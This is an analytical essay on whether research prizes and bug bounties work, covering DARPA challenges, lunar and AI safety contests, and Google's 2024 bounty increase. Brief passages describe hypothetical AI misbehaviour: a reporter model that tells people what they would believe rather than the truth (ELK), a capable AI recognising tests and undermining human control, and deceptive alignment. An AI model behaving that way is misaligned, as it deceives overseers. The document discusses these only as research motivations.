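There is far more data on recognition prizes. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) studied 405 of them, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. It linked each prize to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, which gave 11,539 prizewinning topics. It matched each one with five other topics in the same discipline that had grown at the same pace in the ten years before the prize, measured by papers, citations and numbers of scientists.

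The prizewinning topics began to outgrow the matched topics in the year after the prize. Ten years later, they were producing 40 percent more papers, receiving 33 percent more citations and attracting 37 percent more newcomers than the matched topics. Sixty percent of prizewinning topics outgrew their own matches.

Matching topics on past growth can't rule out that a breakthrough caused both the prize and the growth that followed. Suppose two topics have grown at the same rate for a decade, and then a laboratory working on one of them makes a breakthrough. A prize committee honours the laboratory the next year, before the breakthrough has affected the growth figures. Scientists then move into the topic because the breakthrough has given them new problems to work on, and they would have come without the prize. Jin and colleagues found that topics grew more when the prize honoured recent work.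 This could be because committees are good at spotting fresh breakthroughs, or because prizes steer people towards young topics.

Jin and colleagues say their test does not show causation. They found no sign that research grants explained the growth, but they checked only 2,853 topics funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Growth in one topic may also come at the expense of neighbouring topics. Kudymowa and colleagues describe a study of prestigious medical research appointments in which scientists working close to the winners lost citations, except in neglected fields, where the extra attention made up for the loss.

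### How much private money a prize attracts

The 2022 review by Kudymowa and colleagues for the research organisation Rethink Priorities is the most useful general survey of this evidence. They found only one study that tried to establish a causal effect of inducement prizes on innovation output, the one on agricultural machinery. They believe its finding that the prizes increased patenting, but doubt that evidence from the Victorian era is much use to a modern sponsor. They rely more on the study by Jin and colleagues, perhaps too much, given that Jin and colleagues call their own test non-causal. Overall, they have medium confidence that prizes can spur innovation, and they advise sponsors to spend on prestige and publicity before spending on a very large purse.

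Their best guess is that the average inducement prize of at least $100,000 attracts $2 to $10 of private money for each dollar of prize money, and they are 80 percent confident in that range. They did not vet the underlying figures, which come from different methods and probably over-represent famous prizes. For the Ansari XPRIZE alone, one of their sources implies a ratio of at least ten to one and another gives forty to one. They also list the agricultural prizes as a case where development cost three times the reward, but the 2011 working paper compares the reward with the sale price of one finished machine, not with the cost of development.

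Even an accurate ratio would measure what entrants spent, and some of that spending replaces other useful work. Research gains if a company funds its prize team with money it would have spent sponsoring a yacht race, but it may gain nothing if the company takes engineers off another research project. Several teams may also spend money on the same failed idea.

The ratio also leaves out the cost of running a prize. Kudymowa and colleagues quote Jim English, a scholar of cultural prizes, who thinks a $50,000 award might need $500,000 a year or more for publicity and administration. If entrants spent two to ten times the purse, their spending would total $100,000 to $500,000, which is no more than the sponsor's own. Overheads are surely a smaller share of a $10 million prize, but leaving them out still overstates its leverage.

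For large modern competitions, there is almost no evidence stronger than case histories. Three such competitions, for driverless cars, Moon landers and software repair, had very different results.

### Driverless cars

DARPA, the US defence research agency, held its first race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert in 2004. The best entrant covered about seven miles of a course more than 140 miles long. Eighteen months later five vehicles completed a 132-mile course, and a Stanford University team won the $2 million prize. In 2007 six teams finished a third contest, in which the cars had to obey traffic rules on the streets of a disused air base.

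Google began its driverless-car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, and recruited engineers from rival entrants. The project became Waymo, which now carries paying passengers in cars without drivers. The army, DARPA's own customer, benefited less and came nowhere near Congress's goal of having a third of its ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015.

But researchers were already developing self-driving vehicles before DARPA offered any prize money. Carnegie Mellon University, whose team won in 2007, had been building them since the 1980s. The races may have sped up Waymo's creation by several years or by very little.

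The best quantitative evidence is about the researchers. Kudymowa and colleagues describe a doctoral dissertation by Sigurdson that compared participants in the 2005 race with similar scientists who did not take part, using data on more than 1,600 people. In the ten years after the race, participants' number of different coauthors per year rose by 31 percent relative to the comparison group, and they published more with people from other disciplines. An effect of this kind is plausible, since building a robot car brings computer scientists together with mechanical engineers. But scientists who volunteer for a large team project may already have been about to collaborate more, and an increase in coauthors does not show that the race led to better cars.

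### The Google Lunar X Prize

In 2007 Google and the XPRIZE Foundation, which had run the Ansari contest, offered $30 million in prizes for private missions to the Moon. The largest, $20 million, was for the first team to land a craft, move it 500 metres and send back high-definition video. The organisers extended the deadline several times, but no team had launched when it passed in March 2018.

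The sponsors therefore kept most of their money, as sponsors of pull funding should when every team fails. They had paid just over $5 million for partial progress, such as tests of landing systems and cameras. The teams had to cover the rest of their costs, and many struggled to raise the money. The Israeli team, SpaceIL, needed about $100 million for its mission, so even the top prize would have covered only a fifth.

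Some of the teams carried on. SpaceIL's lander reached the Moon in April 2019 and crashed. The Japanese company ispace, which grew out of another team, crashed landers in 2023 and 2025. In February 2024, Intuitive Machines, an American company that had not entered the contest, made the first commercial soft landing on the Moon. NASA was paying it to deliver instruments there.

The prize helped to create companies and trained engineers who stayed in the business. It should not be credited with the private lunar industry, however, since NASA's delivery contracts gave firms a reason to build landers even without the prize, as well as income along the way. In *Who wins?*, Barnett and Brown (2022) reached a related conclusion from a British aid programme that ran prizes in Ghana, Kenya, Nepal and elsewhere. They found that innovators often needed other support as well before they could take part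 and overcome obstacles.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA provided a great deal of such support in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025. It asked teams to build systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. Anyone can use and modify open-source code for free, and volunteers maintain much of it. DARPA chose seven finalists from 42 entrants and awarded each $2 million (DARPA, 2024). Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that each finalist also received $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language-model credit for the final. Because teams receive this support before the final is decided, a competition like this is partly push funding.

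The organisers planted flaws, most of them modelled on old ones, in real programs. They wanted repairs more than discoveries, so a working patch earned three to six points, while proof that a flaw existed earned one or two. They also used the semifinal to find mistakes in their rules. In that round, a team could score for a patch only if it had proved the flaw itself, which penalised systems that were good at repair but poor at discovery. In the final, the organisers tested each patch against the proofs from all the teams.

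According to the corrected official results in DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11. All 11 were in Java programs, and the systems patched none of the six unplanted flaws in C programs, according to CyberScoop. Team Atlanta, a group from universities and Samsung Research, won the $4 million first prize.

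In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37 percent of the planted flaws, against 86 percent in the final. Some of that improvement must be due to the teams' work. But language models also improved during the year, the rules changed, and the finalists had more freedom in how they used their computing budgets. It is impossible to tell from the percentages how much each factor contributed.

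DARPA also gives an average cost of about $152 per task and compares it with bug bounties, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. This comparison makes the automated systems look cheaper than they were. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending in the final at $359,000, which covers computing and language models but not two years of engineering or the $30.5 million prize fund.

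The follow-up on the real flaws gives a small amount of direct evidence about what the competition added. Woeste describes this work in *Hack to the Future*. It was done by the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a non-profit where Woeste works. By then the list had grown to 27 possible flaws, and engineers reproduced every one, though some did not count as security problems under the affected project's own rules. An existing automated testing service had already found one of the 27, and maintainers had fixed others before the reports reached them. Woeste thinks the competition probably contributed to those early fixes too, because teams had already given the projects new testing code that exposed the same bugs.

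The systems have stayed in use since the final. DARPA arranged for all seven to become open source and set aside another $1.4 million for teams that integrated them into important software. Two of the resulting projects now have a permanent home at the Open Source Security Foundation. One of them, FuzzingBrain, has found 62 further flaws in 26 programs, and maintainers have patched 36 of them. Team Atlanta found another 25, of which maintainers have fixed nine. The teams themselves did most of this work by running their tools on other people's code. Routine use by maintainers on their own code would be stronger evidence of adoption.

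With these patches, the challenge fixed real flaws in software that people use. Whether it made attacks less common is unknown, and attackers can download the same tools. It is also unclear how much of this work would have happened without the challenge, because the companies that donated the language models had commercial reasons to make them better at finding bugs. A researcher could use DARPA's records to test this at least partly. Comparing the later work of teams that narrowly reached the final with that of teams that narrowly missed it would help estimate what the $2 million awards and the final itself added.

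## What have prizes for AI safety research produced?

Most prizes for AI safety research have paid for ideas. Judges have to decide whether an idea is persuasive, whereas DARPA could check a patch by running it. Prizes for ideas have produced some good essays and helped bring people into the field, but few winning entries have visibly affected what any AI developer does.

### The AI Alignment Prize

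In November 2017 Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, two contributors to the forum LessWrong, invited people to send them public writing on AI alignment. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, supplied the money. They planned to give away $5,000. *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round* (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano, 2018) reports that they received more than 40 entries in two months and paid $15,000 to six people.

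Interest then declined, as the figures in LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* show. The last column gives the prize money per entry.

| Round | Entries | Winners | Paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November to December 2017 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| January to April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| April to June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| July to December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

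LessWrong gives the total as $50,000, but the four rounds add up to $60,000.

The average payout per entry rose fivefold while entries fell by three quarters. In the standard model of a contest, having fewer entrants attracts people back because each has a better chance of winning, as one reader argued when the organisers closed the prize. Entrants couldn't know in advance how many rivals they would have, but it still seems that most of them had not been drawn by the money.

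Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2019) said in *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* that they were ending the prize because the number of entries was falling. In the discussion that followed, Slepnev attributed the early entries to novelty and said that the prize offered too little money and prestige. He doubted that ten times the money would help, because he expected it to attract mostly bad entries. He also admitted that running a project without growth was no fun. Another participant suspected that people had tried once, seen how polished the winning entries were, and given up, which would explain why a higher average payout did not bring them back.

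The prize did lead to some new work. Scott Garrabrant won the first round with a classification of the ways a measure can stop tracking the goal behind it. The post had been in his drafts for months, about a fifth written, and he thought he probably would not have finished it without the contest. He also credited the contest with getting him to write publicly at all. Vanessa Kosoy, who won the third round with a research agenda, said much the same about her essay. These are the winners' own accounts, but they are specific, and few prizes of any kind have even this much evidence that they produced work that would not have happened otherwise.

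Other awards paid for work already under way. First prize in the second round went to Tom Everitt, who was partly at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter for a 67-page paper. A reader of the announcement by Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) asked what the point was of rewarding a paper that would have appeared anyway. Christiano evidently wrote the reply, since its writer calls the prize money his own. He wanted a world in which people who do good alignment work have plenty of money, whatever prompted the work. He also warned that if judges rewarded work for having been prompted by the prize, every winner would have to pretend that theirs was.

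The second point is strong because a sponsor can measure additionality across a whole contest but would be unwise to make it a condition of winning. On the first point, the prize is justified as a way of supporting a field, even though some of the money will change nothing in the short run. A later commenter added that paying established researchers at the start could persuade others to train and compete, provided they believed the prizes would continue. That idea went untested because this prize lasted little more than a year.

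The complaint that winners were already in the field came up again at the end. A member of LessWrong's staff looked through the awards and found no winner whose full-time occupation was something other than alignment. Alexander Turner, who had won in the third and fourth rounds, replied that he had been studying and doing research on molecule design. He had worked on his first winning idea for 5 to 10 hours a week, partly for an application to an alignment research centre and partly for a statistics project. In his case the prize rewarded a newcomer, but he was already moving into the field. He later joined Google DeepMind.

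Several people cared more about recognition than cash, as with the agricultural society's medals. Everitt said so when he won. Another reader began working on alignment because the contest gave the impression that serious researchers wanted to hear from amateurs, and was confident that the money was not the reason. Slepnev agreed that prestige was the real solution but pointed out that an organiser can't just decide to have prestige. His critics replied that nobody had properly tried money either, and that people might plan their work around prizes if they came regularly enough for a productive researcher to live on.

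### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit. In early 2022, ARC ran a contest with more money and a much narrower question, about a problem it called eliciting latent knowledge.

Suppose an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show. A thief takes the diamond and props a photograph of it in front of the lens, so the footage looks normal. The predictor may need to represent the theft in its internal calculations to forecast such footage correctly. The developers want to train a second part, the reporter, to read those calculations and answer "Is the diamond still there?"

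The developers can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. A reporter that translates what the predictor has represented would get all those cases right, but so would one that works out what a person watching the footage would believe. The two give different answers only when the footage misleads people, and the developers have no correct answers to train on in those cases.

Entrants proposed ways of training that should produce the translator, and ARC looked for a counterexample, a conceivable case in which the training would produce the other reporter. For instance, an entrant might propose penalizing complicated reporters, on the theory that imitating a person's beliefs is complicated. The counterexample is a predictor that represents the world in such unfamiliar terms that translating them is even more complicated. Entrants could win with an approach that ARC's existing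 counterexamples did not cover, even if nobody knew whether it would work. They did not have to write code or run experiments.

This made the contest unusually open. In the first batch, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) assessed 30 proposals from 25 people and paid $70,000 to eight of them, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. It would have paid another $15,000 to Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist with no career in machine learning, if he had not been on its board. By the end, the contest had received 197 entries and paid $274,000 to 32 winners, according to LessWrong. That was nearly twice as many entries as the earlier prize received in all four rounds, and more than four times the money. But ARC was also better known by then and asked a much clearer question, so the money may not explain the difference in entries.

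Judging was demanding because a counterexample has to come from someone who understands the problem at least as well as the entrant. Assuming, for illustration, a modest two hours per entry, judging the 197 entries would take one expert about ten working weeks. The organisers of the earlier prize had also said that the main resource it required was time. But some of this time was useful beyond picking winners, because entrants learned which ideas ARC had already ruled out and why, and ARC saw how a large number of strangers reasoned about its central problem.

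The contest didn't solve that problem. In a note to *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026), Jacob Hilton, Christiano and Wu of ARC describe the prizes as "more pedagogical" than their latest contest. Hilton won $10,000 in the first batch and a share of another $5,000. He was working at OpenAI at the time and later moved to ARC. The $20,000 winner, Sam Marks, appears to be the Samuel Marks described as an Anthropic safety researcher in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* (Durner). The contest may have helped both find their direction, though Hilton was already working in AI.

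Later researchers have taken up ARC's question more than any winning answer. OpenAI's 2023 paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, on whether weak supervisors can draw out what stronger models know, cites ARC's problem among its precursors. That influence came from ARC's original report, which ARC published before it announced the prize. More recently, Cadenza Labs and a partner ran a competition in detecting lies by AI models. In EleutherAI's *Aletheia retrospective*, one group of entrants describes testing hundreds of detectors on more than 30 datasets to see which would work across different kinds of deception. This is close to the vault problem, but it uses real models, so proposals can be tested by experiment as well as by argument.

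### Paying for arguments

AI Alignment Awards, a contest announced in late 2022, also paid for proposals on goal misgeneralisation and corrigibility. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model learns a goal that fits its training but makes it behave wrongly in other situations. A corrigible AI system lets people correct it or shut it down. The contest required no experience in AI safety. The organisers advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but warned that most would be between $1,000 and $20,000. They received 118 submissions and awarded seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The judges were right to hold back the largest prizes if no entry deserved them, but an entrant who had planned around winning $100,000 would have expected far more than anyone won.

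Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, ran its AI Worldviews Contest in 2023 to find arguments that might change its own views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. It received 135 submissions and awarded $225,000, with two prizes each of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. Several winners argued that the danger was smaller than Open Philanthropy believed. One inferred from financial markets that investors did not expect transformative AI within thirty years. Another put the chance of deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developer's aims, below 1 percent by default.

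The judges did not endorse every winning argument, and accepted that another panel could reasonably have chosen other winners, as is to be expected in an essay contest. More disappointingly, they did not report whether they had changed their minds. Before the contest, their estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe, if human-level AI arrived by 2070, ranged from about 5 to 50 percent. Asking them for new estimates afterwards would have been an easy way to test whether the prize had achieved its purpose, but the announcement of the winners includes none.

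Open Philanthropy gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament on existential risk. The tournament had finished before the contest began, so this was a recognition prize. Open Philanthropy had also recommended $6.3 million in grants to the institute, so the prize can have made little difference to what the institute could afford to do.

Neither contest was aimed directly at AI developers. The Worldviews essays could have affected developers indirectly by changing which research the funder supported, but nobody has documented such an effect.

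### Tests that developers ran

Prizes for tests give developers something they can use without first accepting a theory. In 2022, a group of academic and independent researchers launched the Inverse Scaling Prize, which asked for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Such tasks matter for safety because developers usually expect larger models to be better, so a fault that grows with size could surprise them.

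In one winning task, called hindsight neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was a good decision. Suppose a man pays $100 for a 10 percent chance of winning $200, and happens to win. The bet was still a bad decision, because on average it would lose him $80. The prompt first gives the model several worked examples in which good bets win and bad bets lose, so the model can wrongly learn to judge a bet by its result. Larger models in the original tests were more prone to this error.

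The organisers could test entries on models of several sizes, so the judges had data as well as their own opinions. Anthropic and DeepMind also tested entries on models that the public could not use. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues describe the results in their 2023 paper *Inverse Scaling*. Eleven tasks won third prizes of $5,000 each, but the organisers did not award the $100,000 grand prize or any second prizes.

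Developers then used the tasks on later models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, shows that GPT-4 succeeded at hindsight neglect, a task on which the preceding models had done progressively worse. Wei and colleagues at Google ran all eleven tasks on models of up to 540 billion parameters for *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*. Performance still fell steadily with model size on only four tasks, while on six others it fell and then recovered.

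This is rare evidence that a safety prize changed something a developer did, though it shows a change only in testing, not in design. OpenAI presented the task as an example of an ability that is hard to predict from smaller models, and did not report training GPT-4 differently because of it. The recovery makes this particular fault less worrying, but it also means that a developer could have dealt with several of these faults by building a larger model, as it already intended to do.

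A later contest, SafeBench, offered $250,000 for benchmarks that measure the safety of AI systems. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, announced it in 2024 and chose the winners in 2025. One winner, Cybench, is a set of 40 hacking challenges from security competitions, and Anthropic has used it to assess how dangerous its models might be if an attacker used them. On adoption alone, this is a better result than any of the essay contests achieved. But the award can't have caused Anthropic to adopt Cybench, because Anthropic reported Cybench scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, before the benchmark won its prize. The prospect of an award may have encouraged the benchmark's creators, who published it some months after the contest opened, but they also had the usual academic reasons to publish.

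### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC's 2026 contest has the most exact scoring of any in this field. Hilton and colleagues explain that they would eventually like to find out whether there are unusual situations in which a very capable AI system would undermine human control. Running the system on many test cases may not reveal these situations, because the system might recognise the tests. ARC therefore wants methods that work out a network's behaviour from its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Nobody can yet do this well for trained networks, so the contest begins with networks that have random weights.

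Each network consists of layers of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and replaces any negative total with zero. The organisers draw the weights at random, and the network's input is a list of random numbers from the standard bell curve. An entrant submits a program that receives the weights and must estimate the average value of each neuron in the last layer over all possible inputs.

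This is easy with a single neuron. A neuron with one input X and a weight of 2 has the value 2X when X is positive and zero otherwise. A formula gives its exact average, 2/√(2π), or about 0.80. Somebody who didn't know the formula could estimate the average by drawing random values of X and averaging the results. With 100 draws the typical error would be about 0.12, and cutting it to 0.012 would take 10,000 draws.

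The formula works for every neuron in the first layer. In later layers, a neuron's inputs no longer follow a bell curve and tend to rise and fall together, so a method that calculates layer by layer has to approximate, and its errors carry forward from each layer to the next. Sampling avoids this problem but needs a great many runs.

The scoring takes both accuracy and computation into account:

1. The organisers obtain reference answers by running each network an enormous number of times.
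2. They take the difference between each estimate and its reference answer, square it, and average over the last layer.
3. They multiply this error by the fraction of the computing budget that the program used, with a floor so that a cheap but useless guess can't win. The lowest score is best.
4. If a program exceeds its budget, they score it as though it had answered zero for every neuron.

One of the better published entries had an error of about 1.89 × 10⁻⁷ and used roughly 48 percent of its budget, which gives a score of 0.91 × 10⁻⁷. The budget in the first main phase would have allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. The reference answers took about 15,000 times as much sampling, according to *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) by AIcrowd, the company that hosts the contest.

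ARC strongly expected the best possible programs to avoid sampling entirely. In the warm-up round, which used eight-layer networks, the leading programs built on ARC's own method of calculation. For Phase 1, the organisers increased the depth to 32 layers and added $50,000 in prizes, and ARC's method lost its advantage. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) acknowledges that the best methods were mostly variations on sampling.

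This does not refute ARC's original expectation, since the best programs people found in six weeks may be far from the best possible. But the organisers then made the Phase 2 networks four times wider and half as deep, specifically to make calculation more competitive. A sponsor may reasonably steer a contest towards the research it wants, but it should be more cautious about counting a win for calculation in Phase 2 as support for what it originally expected.

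The most interesting Phase 1 entry for ARC's purposes may have been one that scored poorly. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an entrant's survey of the published methods, describes a program by Team Puffi that calculates without sampling. On a set of test networks, the program's error at the last layer was 77 percent lower than that of ARC's comparable method, but still about eight times that of a good sampling method. A contest that paid only for the score would have given the team no reason to write this program, just as the schoolteacher in Holmström and Milgrom's example had little reason to teach curiosity.

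ARC had anticipated this and set aside $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for the best algorithmic idea, which it chooses at its discretion. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, ARC says it prefers calculation to methods that depend heavily on sampling or fine-tuned constants. These prizes also require entrants to explain their work. In a write-up, one entrant counted 864 submissions that scored better than their own, nearly all without any public explanation. In the first edition of *A technique census of Phase 1*, jamesrahenry wrote that "score prizes reward silence, contribution prizes reward publishing". When entrants did publish, others soon built on their work. One late entry combined two teams' techniques and had the lowest raw error of any method published by then.

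The contest also needed human judges, even though scoring was automatic. When Phase 1 closed, the organisers removed two scores that were far better than any published technique could explain. Another entrant had complained about a program that used the same amount of computation on every private test network but varying amounts on the public ones, which suggested that someone might have fitted it to the public set. For Phase 2, AIcrowd banned computation outside its own metering software and had people review whatever its automatic checks could not settle.

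Phase 2, with $100,000 in prizes, closed to submissions on 17 October, and one entrant wrote on the forum that the winners would be announced on 15 November. A developer could not use a winning program to check a product, because the programs estimate averages in random networks and ARC still has to find out whether such methods can work on trained ones.

OpenAI has contributed to ARC's research by another route, a direct collaboration. ARC had conjectured that some method of calculation always beats sampling by a certain margin, and its staff and visitors spent about a person-year on the idea. On 4 December, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) announced a counterexample, found by an internal OpenAI model, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*. ARC now considers its effort a strategic mistake, because it could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good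 chance of settling such a formal problem.

ARC allowed entrants to use language models freely, partly to learn what the models could do, and one entrant reported that coding agents had done most of the work. Well-specified problems are the easiest to put in a contest, but a sponsor with access to a strong model might now solve them without a contest. A public contest still brings in more approaches than one organisation would try, but how much it adds depends on how much of the winning work the sponsor could have obtained by running a model itself.

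### One judge, after the work

The Corrigibility Research Fund, also new in 2026, plans to reward excellent research from that year. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) schedules $40,000 for the end of September and at least $60,000 for mid-December. The fund has no formula and doesn't ask for entries. Its sole manager looks for suitable work on research forums and elsewhere, and readers can suggest candidates.

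For papers finished before the announcement, this is a recognition prize. It gave people who started afterwards a reason to choose corrigibility, but a rather weak one, because they could estimate their chance of winning only by guessing what the manager would like. The manager helped by publishing some preferences. Papers that make corrigibility look easier or safer than it is are less likely to win, and criticism of the manager's own approach is welcome.

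The arrangement takes little effort, since researchers spend no time preparing entries and the one judge reads work they would probably have read anyway. The drawback is that it depends on a single person's taste. Open Philanthropy admitted that other judges might have picked other winners, and that concern is greater with only one judge. In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, the manager describes having long experience of alignment research but none of grantmaking.

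The fund uses grants rather than prizes to bring in newcomers. One commenter had recommended much the same when the AI Alignment Prize closed, arguing that beginners need gradual support more than a high-stakes contest. *Corrigibility Research Fund grantees round 1* acknowledges that many of the recipients are not established and may produce little of importance. It also lists the risk that the most promising will go to work at Anthropic or otherwise help make AI more capable.

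Sponsors evidently disagree about whether a job at an AI company counts as a success. A winner who takes one might improve the company's safeguards or mainly help it build stronger models. A sponsor could learn which is more common by following its entrants for several years and comparing them with similar researchers who did not enter, as Sigurdson did for the 2005 desert race.

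## Do larger bug bounties bring in more serious flaws?

A research prize usually runs once, so nobody can tell what its entrants would have done for more money. A bug bounty can run for years under the same published rules, and when a company changes the reward, researchers can compare the reports from before and after. They have plenty of material. The browser company Netscape pioneered these programmes in 1995, according to *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023). In 2025 Google paid $17 million to more than 700 people, according to *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* (Zhou and Hui, 2026).

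The best evidence, from Google, suggests that larger rewards bring in more reports of flaws in the most sensitive systems, though perhaps not many more reports overall. It is much harder to tell whether this made any software safer.

### From a report to a repair

Suppose a researcher discovers that she can read other people's files in a Google product, and she sends Google a report with steps to reproduce the problem. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes what happens next. A security engineer reproduces the problem and judges how much harm it could do, which sometimes takes a couple of weeks. If the flaw is real and serious enough, the engineer passes it to the team responsible for the product. A panel then decides on the reward, usually within two or three weeks. Google publishes the maximum reward for each kind of flaw, but the panel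 can add a bonus for an excellent report or pay less for a flaw that would be hard to exploit.

Google marks a report as fixed only when an engineer has verified the repair. The reward panel doesn't seem to wait for this before approving a payment, so a payment shows only that Google accepted the report.

Only 4 to 5 percent of submissions to the public bounty programmes of Google, Facebook and GitHub qualified for payment, according to *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), in which the security consultancy Trail of Bits reviews research by Ryan Ellis and others. Google closes a report if the product is working as intended, if the danger is small enough to accept, or if its own staff have already found the flaw.

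Programmes also usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. Atefi and colleagues collected 25,358 valid reports about Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and 3,905 of them were duplicates. Duplicates are useful evidence because an attacker might also find a flaw that two people have found independently. In the released versions of both Chromium and Firefox, about 9 percent of flaws were later rediscovered. Rediscovery is common enough to make repairs worthwhile, though many flaws might have stayed hidden for years if nobody had looked for them.

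### Google raises its rewards

In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bug bounty programme, after barely changing them since 2013. The top reward, for a flaw that lets an attacker run code on Google's servers, went from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards for minor products stayed almost the same.

Wang and colleagues compared the eighteen months before the change with the six months from July to December. After removing duplicates, they had 957 flaws from 487 researchers. They left out anything that came from research grants or special events. For comparison, they used two smaller Google programmes whose rewards had stayed similar since 2022, one for abuse of its services and one for its open-source software. These had received reports of 367 flaws from 199 researchers.

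The main programme received reports of 35.4 flaws a month before the change and 48.3 a month afterwards, a rise of 37 percent. Reports to the comparison programmes rose by 11 percent. But reports to the main programme might have been increasing already, so Wang and colleagues fitted one trend line to the months before July 2024 and another to the months after. They then checked whether the monthly count jumped at that point or began to climb faster.

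The test was inconclusive. In an earlier version of the paper, the estimated increase was 13 flaws a month, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.5 fewer to 28.6 more. The test may have been too weak to detect an effect, since it had only six months of data after the change and a flaw can take months to find.

Google's cloud products give a better reason for doubt. They had accounted for about 40 percent of the flaws reported to the programme, and in October 2024 Google moved them into a separate programme with similar rewards and its own publicity. When Wang and colleagues excluded cloud flaws, the total did not rise. They note that a large grant in December drew some of the best researchers away from ordinary bug hunting in the main programme. This may partly explain the lack of a rise, but the launch of the cloud programme may also have produced much of the 37 percent increase.

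The evidence is stronger for the highest-impact flaws. Tier 0 is Google's label for its most sensitive systems, where a flaw could have global impact. Researchers found about six Tier 0 flaws in the eighteen months before the change and twenty in the six months after it. A rise that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remains when cloud products are excluded. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as having exceptional merit also became more common. The comparison programmes had no statistically significant rise in any type of flaw.

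Some of this effort probably came from other parts of the programme. Flaws in Google's ordinary applications fell by about half as a share of the total. Holmström and Milgrom would predict this kind of shift when one task starts to pay better than another, and Google presumably wanted it.

Google also redrew its rewards table in July 2024. The highest-paying column in the old table covered applications through which an attacker could take over a Google account, while the new one covers Tier 0 systems and flaws with global impact. If reviewers applied the new label more freely than they would have to earlier reports, part of the rise in Tier 0 flaws is only a change in labelling. Outsiders cannot check this because the data are proprietary, and all six authors list Google Research as an affiliation. To their credit, they report results that weaken their case, such as the one that excludes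 cloud products.

The increase may not have lasted either. Tier 0 and high-merit flaws tapered off in late 2025, perhaps because researchers had already found the easier ones. By then rival companies had raised their own rewards and many researchers were using AI tools, so the later figures are weak evidence of the 2024 change's effect.

### How strongly researchers responded

The number of high-merit flaws rose by 211 percent, while the average payment for one rose by 157 percent. The elasticity, which is the percentage change in number divided by the percentage change in pay, was therefore 1.34, meaning that the number grew proportionally more than the pay. For all flaws, the number rose by 37 percent and the average payment by 177 percent, giving an elasticity of 0.21.

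These figures are less precise than they look. An earlier version of the paper reported that high-merit flaws rose by 278 percent and their average pay by 128 percent, for an elasticity of 2.16. The elasticity for Tier 0 is 7.24, with a 95 percent interval from about 2.2 to 32.4. The interval is wide because researchers found only about six flaws in the earlier period. If they had found nine, at the same average pay, the elasticity would have been about 4.6.

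The result depends even more on whether seriousness is measured by severity, meaning how bad the attack is, or by tier, meaning how important the target is. For flaws that reviewers rated high or critical in severity, the elasticity was only 0.24, barely above the figure for all flaws. The larger rewards seem to have drawn researchers to more important targets and encouraged better reports, but there is little sign that they brought in many more severe attacks overall.

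Average pay is also an awkward measure of what Google changed. In the comparison programmes it rose by 76 percent even though the published rewards stayed similar, presumably because the mix of flaws or the panel's decisions changed. In the main programme, finding more Tier 0 flaws would by itself raise the average payment, so the elasticity for all flaws would understate researchers' response to the new table.

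The elasticity also determines what each additional flaw costs. Google paid an average of $1,507 per flaw, or about $53,000 a month, before raising rewards, and $4,175 per flaw, or about $202,000 a month, afterwards. If the new rewards caused the whole increase of 13 flaws a month, each additional flaw cost roughly $11,500. This is more than the average reward because Google also paid more for flaws it would have received anyway. For Tier 0, the same calculation gives about $17,600. These costs seem low compared with the maximum of $101,010 that Google had just offered for a single report, but they exclude triage.

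### Who responded

Most of the increase in high-value flaws came from people who had already taken part in the programme. They found fewer flaws overall, as normally happens when some researchers lose interest or move on, but more of the flaws that Google most wanted. Wang and colleagues think these participants could have found such flaws all along but had not considered the extra work worthwhile.

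The number of newcomers did not clearly rise, and most newcomers never find a valid flaw. But a few very productive people joined after the change, and newcomers found a larger share of all flaws than in the previous six months or the same months of 2023.

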